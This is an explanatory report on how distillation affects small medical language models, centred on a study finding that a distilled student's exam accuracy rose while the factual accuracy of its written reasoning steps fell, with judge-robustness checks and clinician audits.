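# How reliable the reasoning of distilled medical language models is, and how clinicians should read it

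## Distilled medical models and the reasoning they write

A distilled medical language model is a small model that learned to answer medical questions by imitating a larger one. Its developers have the larger model (the teacher) write worked solutions to thousands of questions, then train the smaller model (the student) to produce text like them. The student's output therefore contains an argument as well as an answer, with findings, mechanisms, candidate diseases and reasons for ruling some of them out. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* that distillation improved a student's answers but made its written reasoning less accurate. This casts doubt on whether clinicians can treat the argument as the grounds for the answer, as they naturally will.

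### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next in a passage. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model only to predict text, using enormous amounts of ordinary writing. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, credit this stage with the model's general command of language and broad knowledge of the world. That knowledge is stored in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small medical models have roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, while the teacher model for one current family has 235 billion.

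A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or rationale, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that produce a trace only when the instructions ask for one from models trained to emit explicit reasoning between special markers. Both kinds generate the trace token by token, just as they generate the answer, and nothing in that process checks medical claims against a source. A fluent trace is therefore good evidence that a model has learned what clinical argument looks like, but much weaker evidence that the argument is right.

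### How distillation works

Jiang and colleagues used a simple, standard distillation method. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general-purpose model, and the student was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions with known answers.

The teacher first answered each question in writing, without seeing the answer key, and the researchers kept the traces that ended on the right option. They wanted two traces for each of 10,178 questions. Where the teacher could not produce enough correct ones, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason toward it. This produced 870 of the final 20,356 traces, or 4.3%. They then fine-tuned the student on the collection, continuing its training on this narrower material for three passes.

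During fine-tuning the student receives the question and the teacher's trace up to some point, and has to predict the token that the teacher wrote next. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is a sum over the whole trace:

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | question, teacher's trace so far)

A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds about 0.7. The formula does not account for medical accuracy. A low probability on the teacher's "hyperkalaemia" (high blood potassium) adds exactly as much as the same probability on the teacher's "however", although getting "hyperkalaemia" wrong can reverse the meaning of a step, while getting "however" wrong is a matter of style. The earlier filtering does not correct this because it checks only the final option, so a teacher's trace with a false step and a right answer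 still goes into the training set.

Distillation can use more than the teacher's finished text. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Google's MedGemma models sampled the teacher's responses together with its logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports 256 sampled logits per token. A student trained this way learns which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce, as well as the one it did produce.

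In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher gives feedback on it, including on passages where the student continues from its own earlier mistakes. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes training on fixed demonstrations first and then with this kind of feedback. In *MedThink*, by Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), the teacher writes a corrective chain of reasoning for each of the student's wrong answers, and these corrections are used in a second round of fine-tuning. However, *MedThink* counts an answer as wrong only when it differs from the teacher's final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the teacher's answer is never corrected.

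### Why hospitals and developers want small models

The main reason for using small models is that hospitals are often not allowed to send patient data outside the institution. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) notes that they must therefore run models on their own premises with limited hardware. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) cite American and European privacy law (HIPAA and the GDPR), as well as the delays and security risks of sending records over a network. Su and colleagues focus on community clinics and mobile health platforms, which don't have enough memory to run a large model. A 27-billion-parameter model needs tens of gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas the 4-billion-parameter MedPsy model ran on laptops and smartphones in its developers' tests with less than 5 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

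MedPsy, a good example of the current generation, consists of two models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Tether, a company better known for its digital currency, described them in November 2026. Their training text came from Baichuan-M3-235B, a large medical model, and the full synthetic collection had about 10 million rows. KMed-31B, from the South Korean internet company NAVER, also dates from November 2026. Its developers trained several specialist models and merged them into one student. The specialist for clinical conversation was first trained to imitate reasoning traces and responses that another large model, Kimi-K3, had written for 50,000 clinicians' queries.

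Google released its first MedGemma models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, in May 2025 and described them in a technical report that July. MedGemma 2 followed on 3 December 2026, and *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. Its small version answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

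Vitabile and colleagues note that small models trained with conventional recipes lose the most performance on tasks that demand a lot of medical knowledge. This is a problem for clinical reasoning traces, which rely heavily on that knowledge.

### Short imitated traces and long rewarded ones

Jiang and colleagues ran their teacher model in "non-thinking" mode, in which it wrote its solution without first generating a long deliberation. The student model therefore learned to write short traces, averaging seven steps.

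Reinforcement learning is another way to train models to produce traces. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This can work without any text from a teacher model. Ren and colleagues describe AlphaMed, a model that developed medical reasoning from rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions. The review *Critique of impure reason* uses the term "large reasoning models" for systems whose training encourages extended reasoning before the answer. Their traces can run to thousands of tokens, and generating them takes time, energy and memory, which matters on a phone.

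Many current models, including MedPsy, have been through both kinds of training. After the imitation stages, MedPsy writes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earns 1.0 for a correct answer with a reasoning block, 0.5 for a correct answer without one, 0.1 for a wrong answer with one, and 0 for a wrong answer without one. A length penalty starts at 2,048 tokens and grows to 1.0 at 4,096, so a correct answer with reasoning that runs to 3,072 tokens earns 0.5. The finished 4-billion-parameter model's responses are 3.2 times shorter than those of the model it started from.

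The reward depends on whether the answer is right, whether the response includes reasoning, and how long the response is, so a block of false physiology followed by the right letter earns the same 1.0 as a sound one. Still, this stage differs from pure imitation because it reinforces whatever wording helps the model reach right answers, whether or not a teacher would have written it. Results on short imitated traces therefore do not necessarily apply to models trained with this second stage.

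### The differential diagnosis, and ruling a disease out

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings, ordered and narrowed as evidence comes in. Ren and colleagues describe a cycle in which the clinician proposes candidates from the first findings, works out what each would predict or which test would separate them, and weighs the accumulated evidence to find the most probable. A clinician rules out a disease when the evidence makes it too unlikely to pursue, which requires the absence of a finding that the disease almost always produces. Many patients with a disease lack one of its common symptoms, and Jiang and colleagues count it as an error when a reasoning step rules out a disease only because such a symptom is absent.

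*Critique of impure reason* includes a short case that is useful partly because it contains an error. A patient has raised pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea. The possible diagnoses are a brain aneurysm and an ischaemic stroke (a stroke from a blocked artery). A CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling. The stated conclusion is that the patient does not have an aneurysm and probably has an ischaemic stroke.

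The passage reads smoothly, but a clinician ought to question its first conclusion, which rules out an aneurysm because the CT scan is clean. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, and a plain CT scan is good at showing the blood that escapes when the bulge bursts. A clean scan is therefore strong evidence against a recent rupture but weak evidence against an unruptured aneurysm, and checking for one requires imaging the vessels themselves. This step is a false exclusion, meaning that it rules out a disease on insufficient grounds. The remaining diagnosis, stroke, is also poorly supported, because a stroke raises the pressure in the skull mainly by making the brain swell, and the scan shows no swelling. The review uses the case to illustrate types of inference, not to give clinical advice, but a reasoning trace can contain a passage like this one.

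### MedQA and what an option letter checks

MedQA consists of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The version that Jiang and colleagues used has 10,178 training questions and 1,273 test questions, each with four options and one correct answer. A program can mark the whole test set by comparing letters, which largely explains why developers quote MedQA scores so often.

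The answer letter carries very little information. A choice among four options amounts to two bits, and blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. If each step in a seven-step trace either contains a factual error or does not, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of error, and the correct letter can follow any of them. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the student chose the correct option, D, both before and after distillation. Its step about option C was correct before distillation, but afterward it equated an impaired ability to dilute with an impaired ability to concentrate, which are opposite failures in the kidney. Because C was a wrong option anyway, the error did not change the score.

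Ferdinan and colleagues cite a starker case from medical diagnosis, a model with 95% accuracy and clinically incorrect logic in 68% of its reasoning.

Removing the multiple-choice options helps only a little. NAVER's team trained one of its specialist models on 13,092 published cases, rewarding it for naming the right diagnosis in free text. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, the team cautions that a matching diagnosis does not show that the differential is complete. Ren and colleagues argue that exam questions also often lack clinically essential context, and they found a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

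Outside an exam, a case may have no definite correct answer. Jiang and colleagues point to a study of cognitive diagnosis in which 298 of 635 cases needed a conference call to settle, and independent raters agreed with the final label 78.3% of the time on average. When the label is this uncertain, a reader depends heavily on the reasoning.

### Four properties of a trace

People may mean any of four things when they ask whether a model's reasoning is good, and a trace can meet one of these standards but not another.

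A step is factually accurate if its content is medically true of the case. The kidney step is inaccurate, regardless of how much it influenced the model's choice of D.

A trace is complete if it includes what a careful clinician would need to consider. It can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. In the CT case, the trace lists aneurysm and stroke but omits a clot in the large veins that drain the brain, which can raise the pressure in the skull and leave a plain scan looking normal.

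Reasoning is logically sound if its conclusions follow from its premises. Suppose a model writes that a ruptured aneurysm bleeds and the scan shows no blood, so there is no aneurysm. A clinician could accept both premises, but they don't rule out an aneurysm that hasn't ruptured. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this property validity. It recommends explicit checks where they exist, such as verifying the arithmetic in a mathematics problem, but clinical inferences can seldom be checked so cleanly.

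A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. If the trace gives the clean scan as the reason for preferring stroke, but the model would have chosen stroke with the scan deleted from the question, the trace is unfaithful, even if it describes the scan accurately. If the model did drop the aneurysm because of the clean scan, a trace that gives this reason is faithful, even though the reasoning is medically wrong.

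Researchers do not agree on one set of criteria for judging reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and accepts that a single step can fail several at once. The scoring guide in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates factuality from 1 to 5, separately from faithfulness, coherence and utility. Two papers that report on "reasoning quality" may therefore have measured different things. Jiang and colleagues measured only factual accuracy, arguing that a false medical statement can harm the reader whether or not the model relied on it.

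## How a distilled model's answers improved while its reasoning got worse

In a May 2026 study, Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as its developers had released it (the base student), fine-tuned it on 20,356 traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, and then tested the fine-tuned model (the distilled student) on the same questions with the same scoring. Only the fine-tuning changed between the two tests, so a difference in model size or original training can't explain the result.

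The researchers trained the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each run took seven or eight hours on at most four data-centre graphics processors, which a university group or a large hospital's research department could afford. The resulting model is experimental, and hospitals can't buy it as a product. The researchers turned off thinking mode in both the teacher and the student, so their findings concern short reasoning traces.

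Each student was trained only once. A second run with a different random seed would produce a slightly different student, but the study's confidence intervals cover only the variation from one question to another.

### Better answers

Fine-tuning raised the student's accuracy on the 1,273 test questions from 72.9% to 76.3% when it answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers also had it answer each question 64 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took its most common answer. Under this majority vote, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%.

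The student's confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the questions into bands by the model's confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of questions in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

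If a model is 90% confident on half of the questions and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other half and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The student's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), fell from 0.158 to 0.106.

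A developer who saw only these numbers would have good reason to release the distilled student. The 84.1% accuracy, however, requires answering each question 64 times. A clinician who asks once gets a smaller gain of 3.4 points and has one trace to read.

### Worse steps

To check the reasoning, Jiang and colleagues took the first of the 64 traces for each question and split it into steps at numbered items or, if there were none, at paragraphs. They gave each step separately to a judge, the large language model Kimi-K2.6, along with the question, the options and the correct answer. The judge labelled each step correct, erroneous or uncertain, and a single false claim made the whole step erroneous. The step-error rate excludes uncertain steps, so for the base student, with 3,117 erroneous and 7,081 correct steps, it is 3,117 / (3,117 + 7,081) = 30.6%.

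| | Correct steps | Erroneous steps | Uncertain steps | Step-error rate | Correct steps per trace | Erroneous steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base student | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Distilled student | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The per-trace columns are the published counts divided by 1,273, the number of traces. The base student's traces averaged more than twice as many correct steps as erroneous ones. After fine-tuning, they averaged about as many erroneous steps as correct ones.

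The student's reasoning became less accurate even though it learned by imitating text that was more accurate than its own. Only 17.3% of the teacher's steps on the same test questions were erroneous, so the teacher's mistakes alone do not explain the decline.

Most of the rise in the error rate came from the distilled student writing fewer correct steps. On average, it wrote about 0.8 more erroneous steps per trace and 2.4 fewer correct ones. If the number of correct steps had stayed at 5.6, the extra errors would have raised the rate to only about 37%. The other 13 or 14 points came from the loss of correct steps.

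Jiang and colleagues' main estimate is that the error rate rose by 16.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7). They calculated the change in the error rate for each question and averaged the changes, so every question has equal weight. They also report a pooled figure for all the steps, which rose 19.8 points, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Pooling gives long traces more weight than short ones. For example, if one trace has five errors in ten steps and another has none in two, the pooled rate is 5/12, or 42%, while the average of the two traces' rates is 25%.

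### An error that reverses the physiology

In the kidney step of the earlier example, the distilled model confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The judge flagged this error, and so did both clinical experts who later checked a sample.

To a reader outside nephrology, this may look like a slip between two related terms. According to *Dysnatremias in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review of sodium disorders, a healthy kidney can produce urine as dilute as about 50 mOsm/kg (a measure of dissolved particles) or as concentrated as about 1,200. A person with healthy kidneys who has 600 mOsm of waste to excrete in a day can therefore do so in as much as 600/50 = 12 litres of urine or as little as 600/1,200 = half a litre, depending on how much they drink.

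If the kidneys cannot dilute urine below 300 mOsm/kg, they can remove at most 600/300 = 2 litres of water a day. If the person takes in 3 litres, and we ignore other losses, a litre stays in the body and dilutes the blood. *Pathophysiology, symptoms, outcomes, and evaluation of hyponatremia* describes this route to low blood sodium, in which water intake exceeds what the body can excrete.

If the kidneys instead cannot concentrate urine above 300 mOsm/kg, the person must pass at least 2 litres a day. Someone who takes in only 1 litre loses more water than they replace, and their blood sodium rises. This patient needs to drink more, whereas the first may need to drink less. Chronic kidney disease impairs both abilities, but according to *Dysnatremias in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the ability to concentrate urine declines faster, so clinicians still have to distinguish between the two impairments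 in patients with the disease.

One might expect this kind of mistake from imitation. "Impaired diluting ability" and "impaired concentrating ability" fit into the same sentences and kinds of explanation, so a student model can learn where such a phrase belongs without learning which of the two is true of the case. One example isn't enough to show that the error arose this way, but it fits the researchers' general explanation that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim.

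### Could the way of measuring explain the result?

The gap might have come from the measurement, because a language model labelled the steps and the two student models wrote in different styles. Jiang and colleagues tested several versions of this objection, mostly on the first 500 test questions, where the main method gave an increase of 16.0 points.

**Writing style.** The base student often wrote numbered outlines, while the distilled student wrote smoother prose, which a judge might treat more harshly. The researchers therefore had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite the base student's steps as prose and the distilled student's steps as outlines, then judge them again. If format had caused the gap in error rates, the swap should have shrunk or reversed it. The distilled student's step-error rate was still higher, at 47.7% compared with 26.1% for the base student, an average increase of 18.6 points per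 question. Kimi-K2.6 also checked that the rewriting had preserved the content, so a peculiarity of that model could have affected the rewriting, the checking and the judging.

Tone did affect another judge's scores. With GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, the pooled gap was 14.3 points under an ordinary prompt but 7.7 when the prompt said to ignore confident or cautious phrasing. Nearly half of the distilled student's initial shortfall with this judge therefore seems to have come from the student's wording. The main audit's prompt also said to ignore tone.

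A step counts as erroneous if any claim in it is false, so steps with more claims are more likely to be erroneous. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a step with three claims has a 27% chance of being erroneous (1 − 0.9³) and a step with six has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶). The distilled student wrote fewer steps, 7.0 per trace against 8.8, and might have put more claims in each.

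The researchers dealt with this by cutting both students' traces with the same rule. When they cut at sentence boundaries, the error rate rose from 60.1% to 77.5% (13.4 points per question). When they cut after a fixed number of words, it rose from 59.1% to 77.3% (15.2 points per question). Both per-question increases are a little smaller than the original 16.0 points, so the original way of cutting may have contributed a few points, but it can't have contributed most of them. Recutting the traces nearly doubled the base student's error rate just because the pieces held more claims, which is a good reason not to compare step-error rates between studies that cut traces differently.

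A model can raise its step-error rate without making any new mistakes by leaving out headings and obvious restatements of the case. This could matter here because the loss of correct steps explains much of the rise. When Jiang and colleagues excluded headings and similar structural text, the increase was still 17.0 points. They also compared steps from the same part of the trace, since the base student's errors were much more common in the last fifth (46.0%) than in the first (8.9%). The distilled student did worse in every part, by 10.0 to 29.3 points, and in every type of reasoning step they distinguished. Some of the lost correct steps may still have been easy ones, but the remaining steps were less reliable than comparable steps from the base student.

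A judge given the correct option might mark down any step that seriously considers another, even if the step is medically sound. The researchers hid the answer key and told the judge not to penalise a step for considering an alternative. The rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%, with an average increase of 14.2 points per question.

An unlucky sample of traces probably doesn't explain the gap. The main audit used one trace out of 64 for each question. On 200 questions, the researchers also audited the second, third and fourth traces and found an average pooled gap of 19.1 points, close to the 19.8 in the full audit.

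**Traces written toward a known answer.** The 870 training traces for which the teacher had seen the correct option are an obvious possible cause of the worse reasoning, because a model that has to argue for a given conclusion may invent support for it. A new student trained without those traces showed an increase of 11.8 points instead of 16.0. So 4.3% of the training data accounted for about a quarter of the increase, but most of it remained. With a single trace, this student still answered 76.0% of questions correctly, against 73.4% for the base student.

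The biggest problem with the measured error rates is that they varied widely with the choice of judge. The two students' rates were 9.7% and 17.3% with GLM-4-32B as the judge, and 18.2% and 26.0% with a third judge, Hunyuan-A13B. The rate was higher after distillation with every judge, but the claim that half of the distilled student's steps are wrong comes only from Kimi-K2.6's judgments.

The two smaller judges also give only weak evidence of the increase, because they left more than half of the steps unlabelled. Counting all those steps as correct shrinks the increase to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B and 0.25 for Hunyuan-A13B. Hunyuan-A13B marked fewer steps as erroneous after distillation, 217 against 264, and the error rate it measured rose only because the number of steps it marked as correct fell much further. Kimi-K2.6 left few steps unlabelled, and its increase stays at about 18 points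 whether they are all counted as correct or all as erroneous. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the smaller judges only to check the direction of the change.

### What the clinical experts found

Judge models can miss the same errors, so two clinical experts also independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Both found that the error rate was about 13 percentage points higher for the distilled student than for the base student, rising from 22.8% to 35.8% in one expert's labels and from 23.7% to 36.6% in the other's. The teacher's error rates were much lower, at 4.4% and 8.3%.

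The experts were more lenient than Kimi-K2.6, particularly toward the distilled student, whose error rate they put about 14 points lower. Applying the experts' rates to the steps that Kimi-K2.6 labelled, about 8.0 per trace before distillation and 6.4 after, gives a more cautious estimate. Erroneous steps rise from roughly 1.9 to 2.3 per trace, and correct steps fall from about 6.1 to 4.1. On this estimate, most of a distilled trace is still correct, but a reader can expect about two errors in it.

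The 13-point figure is less precise than the experts' close agreement may suggest. Both experts labelled the same steps, so their agreement shows that two clinicians apply the standard similarly, but it is weak evidence of whether another sample of steps would give the same gap. If a third of the steps came from each model, sampling error would be about 10 points in either direction. The researchers also drew the sample in fixed proportions and then reweighted it to match the judge's labels across all the steps, so the experts' totals are not completely independent of the judge. The result still supports a real decline, but leaves considerable doubt about whether it is closer to 5 points or to 20.

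Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning also worsened, by a similar or smaller amount, in other capable students and on two more sets of medical questions, though one weaker student improved in both answers and reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) had already reported that fine-tuning on worked examples raised accuracy in medicine and mathematics while information gain, a measure of reasoning quality, fell by 38.9% on average. Information gain doesn't measure factual accuracy, so the study supports the general pattern but can't confirm the rate of false medical statements.

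### How the answers could still improve

Knowledge already present in the base student explains much of how the distilled student could reason worse yet answer better. Jiang and colleagues ranked each question's four options by how often the base student chose them across 64 answers. They then checked which questions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in the distilled student's majority vote.

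| Place of the correct option in the base student's vote | Questions | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 196 | 123 | 0 |
| Third | 56 | 21 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Never chosen | 48 | 7 | 0 |

After distillation, the student model correctly answered 159 questions it had previously got wrong, but got 40 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The net gain of 119 questions out of 1,273 accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%. In 123 of the 159 newly correct answers (77%), the correct option had already been the base student's runner-up. Of the 48 questions for which the base student had never chosen the correct option in 64 attempts, the distilled model answered only 7 correctly.

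A majority vote magnifies changes of this kind. Suppose 34 of the base student's 64 votes on a question go to a wrong option and 22 go to the correct one. The student scores zero on that question, just as it would if the correct option had received no votes. On questions where the correct option had been the runner-up, distillation raised its share by an average of 28 percentage points, or about 18 votes. In this example, the correct option would rise from 22 votes to 40 and win. Across the whole test, though, the correct option's average share rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. This is why majority-vote accuracy rose by more than nine points while single-answer accuracy rose by between three and five.

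A simple statistical model could also predict fairly well, using only the base student's votes, which of the student's missed questions distillation would rescue. Given one rescued question and one that stayed wrong, the model ranked the rescued one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These findings suggest that distillation mostly taught the student to choose better among answers it was already considering, which takes much less new knowledge than writing a sound explanation. To write reasoning in the teacher's style, the student has to state specific mechanisms and associations, even when it doesn't know the facts. Jiang and colleagues propose this explanation but acknowledge that they have not identified the full cause in training. They also cite earlier work in which students' answers improved even when researchers had shuffled the teacher's explanations, placed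 them after the answer or cut them to a few key tokens. Better answers are therefore poor evidence that a student has learned to reason as its teacher does.

The distilled student's traces might also have contained more errors because it was now attempting harder questions. The researchers checked this on 500 questions by measuring the change in step errors separately for each row of the table. Errors increased in all five groups, by 6.0 points where the base student had already been right and by 10.9 where the correct option had been the runner-up. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, the increases average about 8 points, half of the main result, so their direction is more informative than their size. Because errors increased in every group, the newly rescued questions cannot account for the decline.

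The researchers also tested whether the distilled student was picking an option first and then inventing reasons for it. They cut each trace short after every step, added the words "The answer is (" and measured the probability that the student gave to each letter. Before the first step, the average probability of the option it would finally choose fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation. This probability should have risen if distillation had taught the student to decide first and justify afterwards. The lowest probability of that option along the way also fell, from 0.69 to 0.49, so the distilled student wavered more while it wrote.

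This is good evidence that the trace still influenced the answer after distillation. But both students strongly favored their final answer before writing anything. The distilled student's choice stopped changing after an average of 1.7 steps, compared with 1.4 for the base student, in traces that averaged about seven steps. Most of the steps in a typical trace therefore came after the choice had settled, and a false statement in one of them did not change the answer.

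## Which distilled models are most at risk and what training can change

The decline in reasoning described so far was seen in one student, Qwen3-8B, with one strong teacher. Jiang and colleagues also tried four other students, a weaker teacher and several other question sets. Their results give a rough guide to which distilled models deserve the most suspicion.

### Larger students, another family and a weak student

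All five students learned from the same 20,356 teacher traces. Each then answered 500 MedQA questions once, and Kimi-K2.6 judged the steps.

| Student | Correct answers, before → after | Step-error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
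| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

Distillation raised the error rate much less in the larger Qwen3 models than in Qwen3-8B. Averaged by question, the increase was 3.9 points for Qwen3-14B (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.4) and 5.2 points for Qwen3-32B (3.0 to 7.4). These intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether going beyond 14 billion parameters limits the increase any further. Qwen3-32B also lost most of its advantage over the undistilled Qwen3-8B, since its error rate after distillation was 30.6%, about the same as the smaller model's before distillation.

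The problem isn't limited to the Qwen family, since it also appears in Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different developer. The size of Llama's increase is less certain because the share of its traces with numbered steps fell from 68.2% before distillation to 11.2% after. Steps split at paragraph breaks may contain more claims than numbered ones. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by splitting Qwen3-8B's traces again, but not Llama's.

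Mistral-7B is the exception, as both its answers and its steps improved after distillation. It originally got more than half of the questions wrong, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's traces supplied basic competence that it lacked. However, the judge left 14.9% of its steps unlabelled after distillation, compared with 0.1% before, and the step-error rate of 49.1% excludes those steps. If they were all correct, the true rate would be 0.851 × 49.1% = 41.8%. If they were all wrong, it would be 41.8% + 14.9% = 56.7%, and the improvement would disappear.

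None of these students had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about models small enough for a phone, such as the two MedPsy models. Parameter count is also a poor guide to what a model can do. The small version of MedGemma 2 answers about as many MedQA questions correctly as Qwen3-32B did before distillation. How well a new model's base model answered before distillation is a better first guide to where the new model belongs in this table.

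### A weaker teacher, and traces written toward the answer

Jiang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on traces from Qwen3-14B, a much weaker teacher than DeepSeek-V3.2. The increase in step errors and the gain in accuracy were both roughly half as large as with the stronger teacher. The step-error rate rose from 30.6% before distillation to 41.1%, compared with 50.3% under DeepSeek-V3.2, and majority-vote accuracy rose by 4.1 points instead of 9.4.

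This comparison depends on the judge. With Hunyuan-A13B, one of the two smaller judges, the error rate was almost the same under the weak teacher (26.4%) as under the strong one (26.0%). The weak teacher also belongs to the same model family as the student, so its traces may have relied more on facts the student had already learned. The experiment cannot separate this possible effect from that of the teacher's strength.

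Developers can more easily change how they handle questions that the teacher gets wrong. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 was given the correct option after five wrong answers in a row. Leaving out the resulting answer-hinted traces cut the average increase in step errors from 16.0 to 11.8 points, a difference of 4.2 points (confidence interval 2.0 to 6.4). Per trace, a hinted trace appears to have added about eight times as much to the increase as an ordinary one, though the interval allows anything from three to fifteen times.

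The hint may not be the only reason, because hinted traces come from the questions the teacher found hardest, where a student may have the least knowledge to support what it copies. The weaker teacher's training set also complicates the link to hints, since 11.0% of its traces were hinted and the student's reasoning still suffered less. Even so, a developer can leave these traces out and lose almost nothing, and a hospital can ask whether the developer did.

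### Other medical exams, science and mathematics

The next table compares Qwen3-8B before and after distillation on five sets of questions. The distilled student tested on the three medical sets was trained on MedQA. For science and mathematics, Jiang and colleagues trained separate students on questions of those kinds.

| Questions | Correct answers, before → after | Error rate, before → after |
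|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 72.9% → 76.3% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| MedBullets5 (harder clinical cases) | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

The MedMCQA result is the most worrying one for a hospital. The student's answers did not improve on this unfamiliar exam, but its reasoning deteriorated almost as much as on MedQA. The average trace went from about 5.0 correct and 2.4 erroneous steps to 2.8 of each. A clinic whose patients and questions differ from the training material could therefore get worse reasoning from a distilled model without getting better answers.

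On MedBullets5, errors became more common on 195 of 298 questions and less common on 69. The student's error rate was 78.4%, far above the 44.3% of the teacher, which answered 76.5% of these cases correctly. The rates are high partly because the traces were split differently, at sentence boundaries, so the increase in errors matters more than the rates themselves.

The effect did not appear on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The error rate fell by 0.6 points when the researchers pooled all the steps and rose by 1.1 points when they averaged by question. Both changes are small compared with the medical ones.

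The mathematics results are harder to interpret. The teacher solved more GSM8K problems than the base student, but 8.8% of its steps contained errors, compared with 6.7% of the base student's. A student that imitates less accurate steps may get worse for that reason alone. A smaller test on MATH, a harder set of problems, had the same flaw. The judge also left 13.5% of the distilled student's GSM8K steps unlabelled. The increase in the step error rate after distillation is 3.1 points if those steps were all correct and 15.9 if they were all wrong.

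### Why medical reasoning may be especially exposed

Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how tightly an answer constrains the reasoning behind it. In arithmetic, the constraint is usually tight. If a child has 12 apples, gives away 5 and buys 3, a solution that wrongly has 8 apples left after the first step will normally end at 11 instead of 10. Checking the final answer therefore catches many reasoning errors. Checking the option letter in a medical question catches far fewer, as the kidney example showed.

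On this account, the risk is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long justification unchecked, and when the student model can write like an expert but lacks the knowledge behind each claim. The answers must also have room to improve. ARC-Challenge leaves little room because the base student already answered 92.6% of questions correctly, and its explanations are also short. The account doesn't cover Mistral-7B, which had too little competence to begin with.

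The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out others. Jiang and colleagues never measured how tightly answers constrained reasoning. The ARC-Challenge student also learned from 3,303 questions, compared with 10,178 for MedQA, at a higher learning rate and without any answer-hinted traces, and any of these differences might have limited the harm. A more direct test would keep the medical questions and the student the same but change what counts as a correct answer, for example by also requiring a correct reason for rejecting each of the other options. If the explanation is right, step errors should then rise less.

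A simpler explanation of the students' results may be that learning to write in DeepSeek's style pulls models of similar size toward a similar error rate, which depends on how much they know. The three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters had step-error rates between 29.7% and 56.5% before training, and between 45.5% and 49.7% after it. Mistral would then have improved because it started above the rate that training pulls these models toward, and the other two would have declined because they started below it. Three models are too few to establish this, but if it is true, training would raise error rates most in the small models that started with the lowest rates.

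### Other evidence on small and medical models

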